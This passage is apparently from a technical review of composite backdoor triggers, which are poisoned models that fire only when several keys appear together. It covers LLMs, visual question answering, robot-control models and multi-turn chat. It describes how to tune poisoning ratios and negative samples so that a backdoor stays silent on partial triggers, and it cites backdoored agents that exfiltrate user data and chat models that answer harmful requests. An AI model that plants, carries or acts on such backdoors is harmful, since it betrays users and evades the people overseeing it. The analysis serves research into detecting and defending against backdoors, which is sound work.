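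The poisoning ratio η is the number of full-trigger examples as a share of the original training set, and α is the number of negative samples of each kind for every full-trigger example. The researchers normally set α to 1 and ended up with five kinds of negative sample, so a "10% poisoning ratio" on Emotion, which has 16,000 training messages, means adding 1,600 full-trigger examples and 8,000 negative samples. Altered messages then make up 37.5% of the training set. An attacker who runs the training can add that many, but one who can only slip a few examples into somebody else's data may not be able to.

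### Why 2ⁿ − 2 kinds of negative sample were not enough

Each of n keys can be present or absent, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. Excluding the combination with no keys and the one with all of them leaves 2ⁿ − 2 partial triggers. With two keys, the only partial triggers are the two individual keys, so Huang and colleagues began with two kinds of negative sample.

This count assumes that each key can appear only in its own part of the prompt. That is true of a red patch on an image, which can't move into the question, but not of a word, which can appear in any part. If there are n parts and each key may be absent or in any one of them, there are (n + 1)ⁿ arrangements, and all but two are wrong.

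| Keys | Partial triggers if each key has a fixed place | Wrong arrangements if keys can go anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 62 |
| 5 | 30 | 7,774 |

The researchers tested all seven wrong arrangements for two keys. The rates below are how often LLaMA-7B, trained on Emotion with a 10% poisoning ratio, answered "joy".

| "instantly" is in | "frankly" is in | No negative samples | Negatives with one key | All five kinds of negative |
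|---|---|---|---|---|
| instruction | input (correct) | 100.00% | 99.97% | 99.93% |
| instruction | – | 1.86% | 2.37% | 1.42% |
| input | – | 2.06% | 2.33% | 1.15% |
| – | input | 99.96% | 2.61% | 1.66% |
| – | instruction | 93.83% | 3.04% | 1.42% |
| instruction | instruction | 95.22% | 44.25% | 1.42% |
| input | input | 100.00% | 22.62% | 1.74% |
| input | instruction | 93.95% | 3.01% | 1.23% |

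Without negative samples, the model answered "joy" more than 93% of the time in every arrangement that contained "frankly", and about 2% of the time in the others, which is the error rate of an unpoisoned model. So it had learned a backdoor triggered by "frankly" alone. The same happened at poisoning ratios of 1%, 3% and 5%. The paper doesn't explain why the model learned "frankly" rather than "instantly". The key in the input doesn't always have the stronger effect, since lightly poisoned versions of LLaMA-13B and GPT-J reacted more to "instantly" alone in the instruction.

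Training on negative samples that contained only one key fixed the single-key cases, even when the key was in the wrong part of the prompt, but not the cases with both keys in one part. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model is not very sensitive to position. The last row doesn't quite fit this, because the false trigger rate was only 3.01% when the keys swapped places, although the training data had no example of a swap.

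At least two rules would produce this pattern. The model may respond when both words are present and at least one is in its proper place. Or it may have learned an order, "instantly" before "frankly", which the full trigger always has and a swap always reverses. Two words placed at random in the same part will be in that order about half the time, so this second rule predicts a false trigger rate near 50% for same-part prompts. The rates at a 3% poisoning ratio were close to this prediction, at 54.21% with both keys in the instruction, 46.14% with both in the input and 9.09% for a swap. The other ratios fit less well. Splitting the same-part prompts by word order would distinguish between the two rules, but the published results don't include that split.

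To fix this, the researchers added three more kinds of negative sample: both keys in the instruction, both in the input, and the keys swapped. They left out samples with a single misplaced key because the false trigger rates for those were already low. With all five kinds, all seven false trigger rates fell to between 1.15% and 1.74%, slightly below those of an unpoisoned model.

For prompts with three parts, they suggest treating two parts as a unit, building positive and negative samples within it, and then combining it with the third part in the same way. They didn't test this, and they admit that preventing every false activation becomes hard with many parts. They did put three or four keys into two-part prompts, and attack success remained near 100%. But they reported no false trigger rates for these models, so there is no evidence that every key was necessary.

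### How many examples the AND requires

At a 10% poisoning ratio, the attack worked almost every time for all five main models on all three datasets, with false trigger rates close to zero. Smaller ratios are more informative because the model only partly learns the AND. For GPT-J on Emotion at 1%, attack success was 81.50%, but the word "instantly" in the instruction set off the backdoor on its own 32.94% of the time. At 3%, attack success rose to 96.17% and the false trigger rate fell to 3.44%.

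Halving the negative samples undid most of that improvement. With the poisoning ratio still at 3% but α at 0.5, the same false trigger rate was 35.11%. The rate was about a third with 160 or 240 negative samples of each kind, and about 3% with 480. The number of full-trigger examples differed between some of these runs, so 480 isn't a threshold, but a few hundred negative samples of each kind determined whether the model usually required the full trigger or often responded to part of it.

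A composite backdoor also needs more poisoned data than a one-word backdoor. With 1% of the training data poisoned, backdoors that used just one of these keys succeeded more than 88% of the time in nine of ten tests. Composite backdoors in the same five models succeeded between 28.10% and 81.50% of the time.

The attack success rates on Emotion do not rise steadily as the poisoning ratio increases:

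| Model | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 28.10% | 100.00% | 98.30% | 99.93% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 65.35% | 90.03% | 96.70% | 100.00% |
| OPT-6.7B | 53.23% | 99.93% | 97.87% | 100.00% |
| GPT-J-6B | 81.50% | 96.17% | 84.67% | 100.00% |
| BLOOM-7B | 75.17% | 94.47% | 76.70% | 99.67% |
| LLaMA-13B | 70.00% | 89.90% | 99.97% | 98.17% |
| LLaMA-30B | 50.77% | 96.53% | 50.27% | 100.00% |

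Huang and colleagues conclude from the three LLaMA sizes that larger models need more poisoned examples to reach stable performance, but the evidence is weak. At a 3% poisoning rate, the attack worked better on the 30-billion-parameter model than on the 13-billion one, and only the drop at 5% makes the largest model look harder to attack.

### Do models over-learn activation, then suppression?

The researchers explain the uneven results by how much poisoned data the model is trained on. With very little, the model over-learns activation and fires on part of the trigger. With more, it sometimes over-learns the negative samples, and the keys then keep it from firing even when both are present. With even more, it learns the full rule.

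LLaMA-30B supports this explanation best, because its success rates at 1% and 5% are nearly identical but the two models behave very differently.

| LLaMA-30B on Emotion | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keys in place | 50.77% | 96.53% | 50.27% | 100.00% |
| "instantly" alone, in the instruction | 0.55% | 2.93% | 0.87% | 1.19% |
| "frankly" alone, in the input | 39.38% | 0.20% | 0.24% | 0.36% |

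An unpoisoned LLaMA-30B already has a success rate of about 16%, mostly from messages that really are joyful, so the poisoned model's rate should be corrected before comparing it with the false trigger rates. Excluding that 16% of messages lowers the success rate from 50.77% to about 41%, since (50.77 − 16) / (100 − 16) ≈ 0.41.

At 1%, both keys together triggered the backdoor about 41% of the time, and "frankly" alone triggered it 39% of the time. The second key added almost nothing, so the model had not learned an AND. At 5%, both keys together again worked about 41% of the time, but either key alone worked less than 1% of the time. This model did require both keys, but the backdoor often failed to fire when both were present, which is what over-learned suppression would produce.

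The false trigger rates at 5% were also lower than in the unpoisoned model, where they were around 1.7%. The poisoned model may have learned to treat a key as evidence against "joy", or it may have mislabeled fewer messages as joyful because it was a better classifier overall. Its accuracy on clean messages was 94.07%, compared with 92.47% for the unpoisoned model.

Other results don't fit this account well, since it implies that LLaMA-7B should have over-learned activation at 1%. Without negative samples, the same share of full-trigger examples gave an attack success rate of 99.87%, so 160 examples were enough to teach activation. With all five kinds of negative sample, the rate was 28.10%, or about 14% after the same correction, while "frankly" alone activated the backdoor 16.73% of the time. The negative samples were already suppressing the backdoor at the lowest ratio, before the model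 could tell a full trigger from a partial one.

The data has five negative samples for every full-trigger example at 1%, 5% and 10%, so its balance doesn't change between the stages either. Any shift from activation to suppression would therefore have to come from the way training proceeds. When the researchers did change the balance by raising α for GPT-J at 3%, attack success fell only slightly.

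The clearest counterexample is LLaMA-7B trained without negative samples, which had no suppression to learn. Its success rate still fell from 99.97% at 3% to 89.70% at 5%, then rose to 100% at 10%. The drop was much smaller than LLaMA-30B's.

Ordinary variation between training runs could explain part of this. The researchers repeated each evaluation three times but don't mention repeating the training, so each figure probably describes one trained model. Chance alone doesn't explain this very well, since three of the seven models dropped by more than ten points at the same ratio and none did at 10%. Still, the over-learned suppression is a guess. There is much better evidence for the simpler claim that a model with too few examples responds to single keys and needs more to tell the full trigger from a partial one. Training each model several times at 5%, with different random seeds, would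 show whether the drop is real.

### Accidental activation is a different test

Newer evidence comes from *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, the 2026 study of agents that call software tools. Its backdoored agents look up a user's stored details and send them to the attacker when a query contains every word of a trigger, such as "OBS" (a program for streaming video) and "Twitch". In all three models, ordinary queries set off the backdoor less often as the trigger got longer:

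| Model | One word | Two words | Three words | Five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-12B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These rates don't show that the agents ignore partial triggers. The researchers chose trigger words that were more than ten times as common in text about the subject as on the general web, so most of the ordinary queries probably contained no key. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, put a single key in every test message.

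The training data suggest that the backdoor may fire on partial triggers. They contained 2,500 queries for each combination of trigger words, plus clean queries with none of those words, and the paper describes no negative samples with only some of them. Zhang and colleagues trained an XLNet in a similar way, and it was wrong on 80% of inputs with only one trigger word. The example triggers also include both "OBS" alone and "OBS" with "Twitch", and a model trained on both would have to fire on "OBS" alone.

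For Qwen-7B on streaming queries, attack success rose with each added trigger word, from 94.3% with one word to 97.9% with five. This hints that the model adds up evidence from separate words, because a strict AND would have more ways to fail with each added condition. However, longer triggers may also work better because they are more distinctive. A direct test would send queries about OBS that never mention Twitch to a model trained only on the OBS-Twitch pair. The study's activation tests include no such queries.

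## Can conditions of different kinds be joined, and does one take over?

A trigger can join conditions of different kinds, but one condition often takes over, at least when there is little poisoned data. Researchers have combined a word with a patch on a picture, a word with the length of the input, and a robot's pose with an image pattern and an instruction. The conditions in such triggers are rarely equally easy to detect.

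Suppose a network detects the trigger word every time but barely detects the trigger patch. A training example with both keys then produces almost the same activations as a negative sample with only the word, but the network is trained to give different outputs for the two. It can't fit both, so it gives the target output for some of each. An example with only the patch produces almost the same activations as a clean one, so it doesn't activate the backdoor.

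A backdoor with this problem has a high false trigger rate for one key and a rate near zero for the other. This difference is visible only if researchers report each key's rate separately.

### A word and a patch

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, planted a backdoor meant to make the model answer "wallet" only when two keys are present: a small square patch in the centre of the picture and the word "consider" at the start of the question. When every poisoned example contained both keys, the models generally learned to respond to just one, usually the word. Adding examples with only one key and the correct answer reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. With 1% of the data poisoned and a patch of a single colour, the word alone still set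 off the backdoor on almost 30% of questions on average, compared with less than 0.3% for the patch alone.

Huang and colleagues found the same imbalance in LLaMA models adapted to take images, using a red patch and the word "perhaps" as keys. For LLaMA-7B on visual questions, when the poisoning ratio rose from 1% to 5%, the rate at which the word alone activated the backdoor fell from 21.88% to 6.00%, and attack success rose from 88.97% to 95.70%. In some other settings the word alone activated the backdoor more than 60% of the time, but at a 10% poisoning ratio all the false trigger rates were below 10%. The patch alone stayed near 0% in every test. The word was therefore always the dominant key, whereas the dominant key varied from model to model when both keys were words.

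The two groups explain this differently. Huang and colleagues suspect that a meaningful word gives a language model stronger features than a meaningless red square. Walmer and colleagues attribute it to what they call signal clarity. The word reaches the network intact, but the picture first passes through an object detector that wasn't trained to detect the patch and that the attacker can't change. The detector may distort or drop the patch.

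Walmer and colleagues tested their explanation by designing patches that the detector would respond to strongly. The best one made the detector report purple flowers. Each figure below is an average over eight models, and the trigger word was the same throughout.

| Patch | Data poisoned | Word and patch | Word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magenta square | 0.1% | 66.7% | 45.1% |
| Magenta square | 1% | 78.5% | 22.7% |
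| "Purple flowers" patch | 0.1% | 91.1% | 1.3% |
| "Purple flowers" patch | 1% | 98.3% | 1.1% |

The word is present in both columns, so the gap between them shows how well the model detects the patch. With the magenta square and 0.1% poisoning, the model did only somewhat better than chance. Raising the poisoning to 1% halved the rate for the word alone, but using the clearer patch at 0.1% reduced it far more.

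The researchers also tried pieces of ordinary photographs showing the same kinds of object, and these often worked worse than plain squares. So a recognisable picture isn't enough, and the strength of the detector's response seems to be what matters. This favours the signal-clarity account, at least for these models. Huang and colleagues used a different kind of model and only one patch, so their explanation remains a guess.

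Another piece of evidence comes from backdoors with just one key. The word as sole trigger worked 100% of the time, and a single-colour patch as sole trigger only 58.6% on average. Yet the two-key backdoors with single-colour patches succeeded 77.2% of the time. Requiring a second key shouldn't make a backdoor fire more often, and the likeliest reason is that the word was doing some of the patch's work. (The success rates for patches alone varied widely between models, so the comparison is rough.)

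The rest of the network matters too. With the same detector and the optimised patches, the attack succeeded about equally often in the smallest question-answering model (88.0%) and the largest (88.6%). But the word alone activated the backdoor 12.2% of the time in the smallest model and 7.2% in the largest. The largest model was apparently better at using a faint signal.

### A word and the length of the input

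A language model has to represent the position of each token (a word or piece of a word), or it couldn't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Its activations therefore carry information about the input's length. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) showed that length can work as a trigger without any special word. As few as 90 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 91.43%.

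They then joined the two kinds of condition. The backdoor should fire only if the input starts with "cf" and has at least a certain number of tokens. The training data covered all four rows of the truth table:

| Starts with "cf" | Long enough | Output in training | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | correct | 3,000 |
| yes | no | correct | 300 |
| no | yes | correct | 300 |
| yes | yes | target | 300 |

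Even so, the trained model began to respond to "cf" in inputs that were still too short. Wen and colleagues call this feature dominance. The token "cf" is distinctive and either present or absent, while length changes by degrees, and neighbouring positions have similar representations inside the model. Length worked well as a trigger by itself, so a condition that is effective alone can still be overridden by a stronger one when the two are combined.

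They fixed this by training on more negative samples with lengths close to the threshold, where the model had been making its mistakes. Afterwards, inputs that started with "cf" but were shorter than the threshold produced the target output about as often as in a clean model, and the backdoor activated reliably once the input length crossed the threshold.

The diagnosis that "cf" dominated is less certain than the remedy, because backdoors that used length alone also fired early. One was supposed to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) at 64 tokens. It did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens and 55% at 63, and didn't reach 100% until 67. An imprecise length threshold could therefore explain some of the early activation with "cf", even if the word wasn't dominant. Activation far below the threshold would be a clearer sign of dominance, but the paper gives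 no figures for that. It also gives no rate for long inputs without "cf", so we know less about whether length alone sets off the combined backdoor than about whether the word alone does.

### A pose, an image pattern and an instruction

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by predicting its next movements from its joint positions, camera images and a written instruction. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, planted a backdoor with a key in each of these inputs: a slightly altered starting pose, a checkerboard-like pattern over the camera image, and the word DISRUPT in square brackets at the end of the instruction. A different suffix, RESTORE, should keep the robot behaving normally even when the pose and the pattern are present.

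They trained SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter model, on recordings of robot arms sorting cubes and picking up and placing a toy brick. They then tested it on 100 held-out frames for each task and counted how often the first predicted movement was close to the one the attacker chose.

| Keys present | Cube sorting | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|
| Pose, image and suffix | 71% | 63% |
| Pose only | 0% | 0% |
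| Image only | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix only | 0% | 0% |
| Pose and image | 0% | 0% |
| Pose and suffix | 0% | 0% |
| Image and suffix | 0% | 0% |

Taken at face value, this is the cleanest AND of any backdoor with keys of different kinds, and Syeda and Elmahallawy conclude that every key is necessary. But a count of zero in 100 frames is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The image-only test also used a weaker image key than the full trigger did, with only half of the two-part pattern. In a related backdoor that needed just the pose and the image, activation by the image alone rose from 0% to 12% when the researchers replaced the two halves with a single full-strength pattern.

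A more basic problem is that the paper contradicts itself about the training data. A quarter of the frames in the DISRUPT episodes were negative samples, which the researchers divided evenly among the six partial modes. The names of three of those modes include the suffix, but the text says that all six leave it out. If training did leave it out, the model never saw DISRUPT paired with a correct action, and it would be surprising that the backdoor never fired in those three tests, since most other networks trained without the relevant negative samples fired on the easier key. If the tests also left the suffix out, three of the zeros are not evidence about the suffix. The row for pose and suffix matters most, because it is the only evidence that the image pattern is needed when the other two keys are present.

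A rate of 0% means only that the predicted movement wasn't close to the attacker's, so the robot may still behave abnormally. For a backdoor that needed only the pose and the suffix, Syeda and Elmahallawy reported how often predictions on cube sorting were close to the attacker's movement and how often they were close to normal. The pose without a suffix never produced the attacker's movement, but only 24% of the predictions stayed close to normal, compared with 95% when the instruction ended in RESTORE. In the training data, the altered pose always came with one of the two suffixes, so the model had no example of the pose alone. The false joint reading might also disturb a model with no backdoor. The paper doesn't report how often predictions stayed close to normal in the six partial modes.

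Some wrong suffixes also activated the same pose-and-suffix backdoor. With the pose in place, the correct suffix, DISRUPT, activated it 67% of the time, KEY in brackets 48%, and STOP in brackets 32%. Ordinary phrases such as "attack now" never did. The model seems to have partly learned "some word in brackets" as its condition, which a test that only removes keys would miss.

The version with just a pose and an image pattern shows that an AND that works on one task may not work on another. On cube sorting, it succeeded 79% of the time with no false activations. On pick-and-place, the full trigger worked 43% of the time and the false trigger rate was 46%, so the second key added nothing. The main results combine the false triggers into one number, so we can't tell from them whether the pose or the image had taken over.

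Syeda and Elmahallawy repeated the three-key attack on OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, and attack success fell to between 24% and 50%. OpenVLA doesn't take joint positions as input, so they wrote the pose into the prompt as text, which means the experiment joined an image with two pieces of text. They also filmed a physical robot arm, but they scripted its movements instead of having a poisoned model control it.

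### Keys in different turns of a conversation

A chatbot's input usually includes the whole conversation so far, so an attacker can put the keys in messages sent several minutes apart. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (Hao, Yang and Lin, 2024) uses subjects as keys instead of fixed words. In one design, the model should refuse a harmful question about robbery or drugs unless the other subject came up earlier. In another, a harmful question about robbery follows a harmless conversation about banks.

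For Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the two designs succeeded 94% and 93% of the time. A model trained without the poisoned conversations gave the same pattern of answers 12% and 3% of the time. When only one harmful subject appeared, the backdoored model refused 96% of the questions and the clean one 94%, so the backdoor caused no measurable false activation. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, had lower success rates of 76% and 86% and refusal rates of 92% and 88%. Further safety training on ordinary conversations reduced Vicuna's success rates to 72% and 71%.

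High refusal rates make it unlikely that one subject dominates, but what the model learned about the earlier turn is still unclear. The single-subject tests came from a collection of harmful requests, so they don't show what happens when a robbery question follows a harmless conversation about, for example, gardening. A model that had learned to answer the robbery question after any friendly conversation, whether or not it was about banks, could also pass these tests.

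Short inserted keys allow a stricter check. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) put one key in each of two user messages, using rare strings such as "bb" and "cf" or the names "John" and "Jeff". The backdoor was meant to make the model refuse to answer a harmless question. They added negative samples with only one key, which they call half triggers, and measured the false trigger rate separately for each key. With rare strings and 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded over 99% of the time on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and they report that the backdoor activates only when both keys are present.

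Their design borrows from threshold secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and k − 1 reveal nothing. Secret sharing mathematically guarantees that an incomplete set is useless. The attacker wants the same from an incomplete trigger, but training only ensures that it rarely activates the backdoor. Tong and colleagues also found that the backdoor worked wherever the two messages appeared in the conversation. This fits the earlier finding that language models don't learn the placement of keys unless the training data require it.

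Some conditions don't depend on what the user writes. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor that fires at chosen turns of a conversation, and defines a composite version by multiplying two values that are each 0 or 1:

activation = g(t) · h(uₜ)

Here g(t) is 1 if the turn number t is on the attacker's list, and h(uₜ) is 1 if the content of the user's message at that turn meets a condition. The product is 1 only if both are 1. This is the intended rule, but a trained model could still depend mostly on the content, as Wen and colleagues' model did with "cf".

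The key can also be in the chatbot's own replies. Hao and colleagues left replies out of their design because they assumed an attacker can't control them directly. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) drops that assumption and has the model generate the trigger in an earlier answer, where defences that examine only the user's messages won't find it.

Length is a special case because a conversation can meet a minimum length just by continuing. Wen and colleagues trained a model with a backdoor, triggered by length alone, that makes it output a command to email the conversation to the attacker. In tests with simulated users who were only chatting, the model produced the command in 1% of trials below 500 tokens, 37% between 500 and 700, and 78.1% at 700 or more. If an attacker combined a word with a minimum length, the length condition would protect against accidental activation only until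 the conversation reached that length, after which the word alone would be enough to activate the backdoor.

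## What computation keeps a network silent until every part is present?

At least three simple computations would produce the truth table of a composite backdoor: a unit with a threshold, a competition between output labels, and a multiplication in which one signal controls whether another gets through. What follows is theory. The numbers only illustrate how each computation behaves, and a trained network may mix them or do something else. (The next section covers what researchers have measured inside real models.)

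Let x₁ and x₂ stand for how strongly a network detects the two keys, with 0 for absent and 1 for clearly present. Weak or partly hidden keys fall in between.

### A unit with a threshold

Many networks use the function ReLU(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A single unit can then compute

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

The sum x₁ + x₂ is 0 with no key and 1 with one key, so the unit outputs 0 in both cases. With both keys the sum is 2 and the unit outputs 0.5. If a later layer multiplies this by 20, the target label's logit rises by 10, which would almost always make it the largest logit.

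The threshold doesn't have to be 1.5. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper on how networks compute with many features at once, uses ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If each key is either fully present or absent, this outputs exactly 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. But a lone key sits right at the threshold, so any stray signal gets through. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general trade-off. A threshold θ leaves a margin of θ − 1 against firing on one key and a margin of 2 − θ for firing on both, and these margins add up to 1. Raising the threshold to prevent false activations therefore makes the full trigger easier to miss.

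The unit receives only the sum, so it responds the same way to two keys at normal strength as to one key at double strength. If a repeated word or a very large face doubles a key's signal, that key alone triggers the backdoor. To prevent this, earlier layers have to limit each signal's strength.

### Competition between labels

When the keys are familiar objects with labels of their own, the network doesn't need a unit for the combination. In Lin and colleagues' simplest experiment, an airplane (A) and an automobile (B) together should be labelled "bird" (C). Let a and b be the strengths of the airplane and automobile features, and suppose the last layer computes

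logit A = 4a

logit B = 4b

logit C = 3(a + b) − 1

| Picture | Logit A | Logit B | Logit C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1 | some other label |
| Airplane only | 4 | 0 | 2 | airplane |
| Automobile only | 0 | 4 | 2 | automobile |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 5 | bird |

Either object raises the "bird" logit, while the "airplane" and "automobile" logits each depend on only one object. With a lone airplane, the "bird" logit rises to 2, but the "airplane" logit is 4, so the network predicts "airplane". With both objects, the "bird" logit is 5 and the other two are at most 4, so the network predicts "bird".

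The trigger can fail when its features are weak. If both are at half strength, all three logits tie at 2. C beats A when 3b > a + 1, and beats B when 3a > b + 1. So if the airplane is at full strength, the automobile must be above two thirds. If the automobile is only at half strength, C's logit is 3.5, below the winning logit of 4.

An experiment could distinguish this competition from the thresholded unit, because strengthening one key raises the strength required of the other in the competition but lowers it in the thresholded unit. Enlarging one face in a composite while shrinking the other might therefore show which is at work. In the nearest existing test, Lin's group varied the size of the pasted face and found that size made little difference, but the network may detect a face about equally strongly at all the sizes they tried.

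The tie at half strength comes from the constant in logit C. If logit C is 3(a + b) − c, two equally strong keys fire the backdoor when their strength is above c/2. Training could produce a smaller c, which would let weaker keys fire the backdoor, although the constant also keeps the target label's logit low when neither key is present.

An inserted word or patch has no label of its own to compete with the target, so the correct label has to keep the backdoor from firing on a partial trigger. Suppose each part of the trigger adds 3 to the target's logit, and the correct label's logit starts 4 above the target's. One part is then too little to fire the backdoor, but two are enough. The correct label's lead varies between inputs, however, so a backdoor of this kind would fire on some partial triggers and fail on some full ones. If the lead is only 2, one part fires the backdoor, and if it is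 7, even both parts fail. The N-to-One image attack behaved much like this, often firing on a single mark.

In a real image backdoor, the competition would need only new weights in the last layer, provided the layers below already track both objects. Lin and colleagues came close to testing this directly when they retrained only the last layer of a clean CIFAR-10 network. The attack succeeded only 22.5% of the time, which suggests that new weights in that layer were mostly not enough. The half-objects in those composites may produce weak features, and a network trained on single objects may also suppress one feature when another is strong. Retraining deeper layers could fix either problem and still leave the final decision to a competition.

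### One signal that lets another through

Multiplication gives an AND directly, because x₁x₂ is zero whenever either key is absent. Language models can do something close to this with attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a text. At each position, an attention head assigns a weight αⱼ to every position j it can see and then takes a weighted average:

output = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

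The weights are positive and add up to one, and vⱼ is the information from position j. One key can set the weight and the other can supply the information.

Suppose a head chooses between the position of the second key and a neutral position that offers nothing. An earlier layer has passed on whether the first key is present, and the head gives the second key's position the weight

α = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 10x₁))

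This is 0.7% without the first key and 99.3% with it. If the second key's position would add 6x₂ to the target logit at full weight, it adds 0.04 with the second key alone, 0 with the first alone and about 5.96 with both. Because the keys play different roles, only the second affects the target logit on its own.

In most chat models, a position can only draw on earlier positions, so an attention head at the word "frankly" could attend to "instantly" only if "instantly" came first. A gate built on such a head would depend on the order of the keys, which might explain why the backdoor in one of Huang and colleagues' models rarely fired when the two words swapped places. This is a guess, since a head at the end of the prompt could attend to both words in either order.

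The three computations agree when each key is either absent or at full strength. They differ in between, and when one key is unusually strong:

| Keys | Thresholded unit | Competition: C's lead over its stronger rival | Product x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at full strength | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Both at full strength | 0.5 | +1 | 1 |
| Both at half strength | 0 | 0 (tie) | 0.25 |
| One at full strength, the other at 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
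| One at double strength, the other absent | 0.5 | −3 | 0 |

The last row best distinguishes them, because only the thresholded unit fires on a single exaggerated key. The product best tolerates a weak second key, although the layers above determine whether 0.25 or 0.6 is enough to change the output.

### An AND, and why it isn't an XOR

The attack by Lin and colleagues implants an AND condition. The target label's column in the truth table is 0, 0, 0, 1, so the network gives that label only when both parts are present. Lin and colleagues call this an "XOR-like condition" and illustrate it with a drawing in which the space between classes A and B goes to class C, but XOR is true when exactly one of two things is present.

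The three logit formulas above give A for A alone, B for B alone and C for both. They also assign a wedge of space between A and B to C, as in the drawing. Each formula is a weighted sum plus a constant, and the network outputs the class with the largest logit. None of this computes an XOR, which would be necessary if one output had to be on when exactly one object was present and off otherwise.

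The difference matters because a single threshold can compute AND and can't compute XOR. Suppose a unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t. For XOR, four things must hold:

- 0 ≤ t, so that it stays off with neither key;
- w₁ > t, so that it fires on the first key;
- w₂ > t, so that it fires on the second;
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, so that it stays off with both.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t. So w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. AND reverses the last three conditions, and weights of 1 with a threshold of 1.5 satisfy all four conditions.

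XOR needs a second unit to cancel the first when both keys are present. For instance, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 0 with neither key, 1 with either alone and 0 with both. A deep network has plenty of units to compute this, but calling the composite backdoor "XOR-like" still makes it sound harder to build than it is.

### The margin shrinks as keys are added

With n keys, a thresholded unit has to separate a sum of n from a sum of n − 1, a difference of one part in n. A missing key therefore removes half the full signal when there are two keys, but only a tenth when there are ten.

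Li and colleagues' model can be used to estimate how this affects the error rate. A layer with d numbers stores many features as random directions, k of which are active at a time. The directions overlap slightly, so a unit that reads one feature also picks up noise from the others. For a unit that adds up n features, the noise is typically about √(nk/d). As n increases, the noise grows but the distance from the halfway threshold stays at 0.5, so errors become more likely.

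The table below uses k = 50 and d = 4,096 as example values. The last two columns give the strength each key must exceed for the backdoor to fire, assuming all keys are equally strong. The competition column extends the airplane example to more labels, keeping C at 5 when every key is present and at 2 when one is missing.

| Keys | Missing key as a share of the full signal | Unit fires although one key is missing | Strength needed, thresholded unit | Strength needed, competition |
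|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.07% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.5% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 20% | 2% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Trained networks can do better than random directions, for instance by detecting the keys more cleanly than other features. Still, the pattern suggests that a backdoor with many keys is more likely to fire when one is missing and to fail when all are present but one is partly hidden. The success rate of Lin's face recogniser fell only slightly when the trigger required more people, but a network can keep that rate high by lowering its threshold. The backdoor would then fire more often without the full trigger, which would show up only in tests with one person missing.

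Li's group also proved that, in their model, only the cases with n − 1 and n active inputs limit how well an AND can work, because cases with fewer active inputs are further from the threshold. This supports Yang and colleagues' shortcut of leaving single words out of their negative samples. But the proof covers units that sum their inputs with equal weights, and a trained network may give one input most of the weight.

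### No output, but a trace inside

A network can give the correct label on every partial trigger and still react to the key. In the competition example, a lone airplane raises the logit for "bird" from −1 to 2. Softmax over the three labels then gives 87% to "airplane" and 12% to "bird", compared with 0.7% for "bird" if its logit had stayed at −1. The probability of the target label, "bird", is more than fifteen times higher, but the network still predicts "airplane" and the false trigger rate is still zero.

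When only one key is present, the thresholded unit passes nothing on to the target logit. The key still has an effect earlier in the network, where its feature is active and raises the unit's input from −1.5 to −0.5 before ReLU sets the result to zero. (Many recent language models use smoothed versions of ReLU that don't return exactly zero, so in those models a little would get through.) The attention gate leaks 0.04 for one key and nothing for the other.

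The false trigger rate counts only the final label, so it can't distinguish these cases. Someone with access to the logits could distinguish them by adding one key to many inputs and checking whether the target's logit rises. The section on searches discusses whether a defender who doesn't know the keys can make use of such a rise.

Training can also produce a rule that leaks heavily and contains no AND. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs. When ten or more inputs were active at a time, some of the networks learned roughly 0.4(v₁ + v₂) for each pair of inputs v₁ and v₂. This gives 0.4 for one input and 0.8 for both, instead of 0 and 1. A cut-off at 0.6 would still classify every case correctly, at least without noise, so the rule would look like a perfect AND in a test that records only the final decision.

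### Many ANDs in few neurons

Although a single thresholded unit can compute an AND, research on superposition gives reasons to doubt that a composite backdoor has its own neuron, which someone might find and remove. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which works because only a few features are active at once.

Hänni and colleagues asked how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair among m features. With one neuron per pair, 100 features need 4,950 neurons. Their construction shares neurons instead:

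1. Connect each neuron to a small random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 and a constant of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are active.
2. To read the AND of two particular features, average all the neurons connected to both.
3. Other active features sometimes make these neurons fire by accident, but few features are active, so the average stays close to the right answer.

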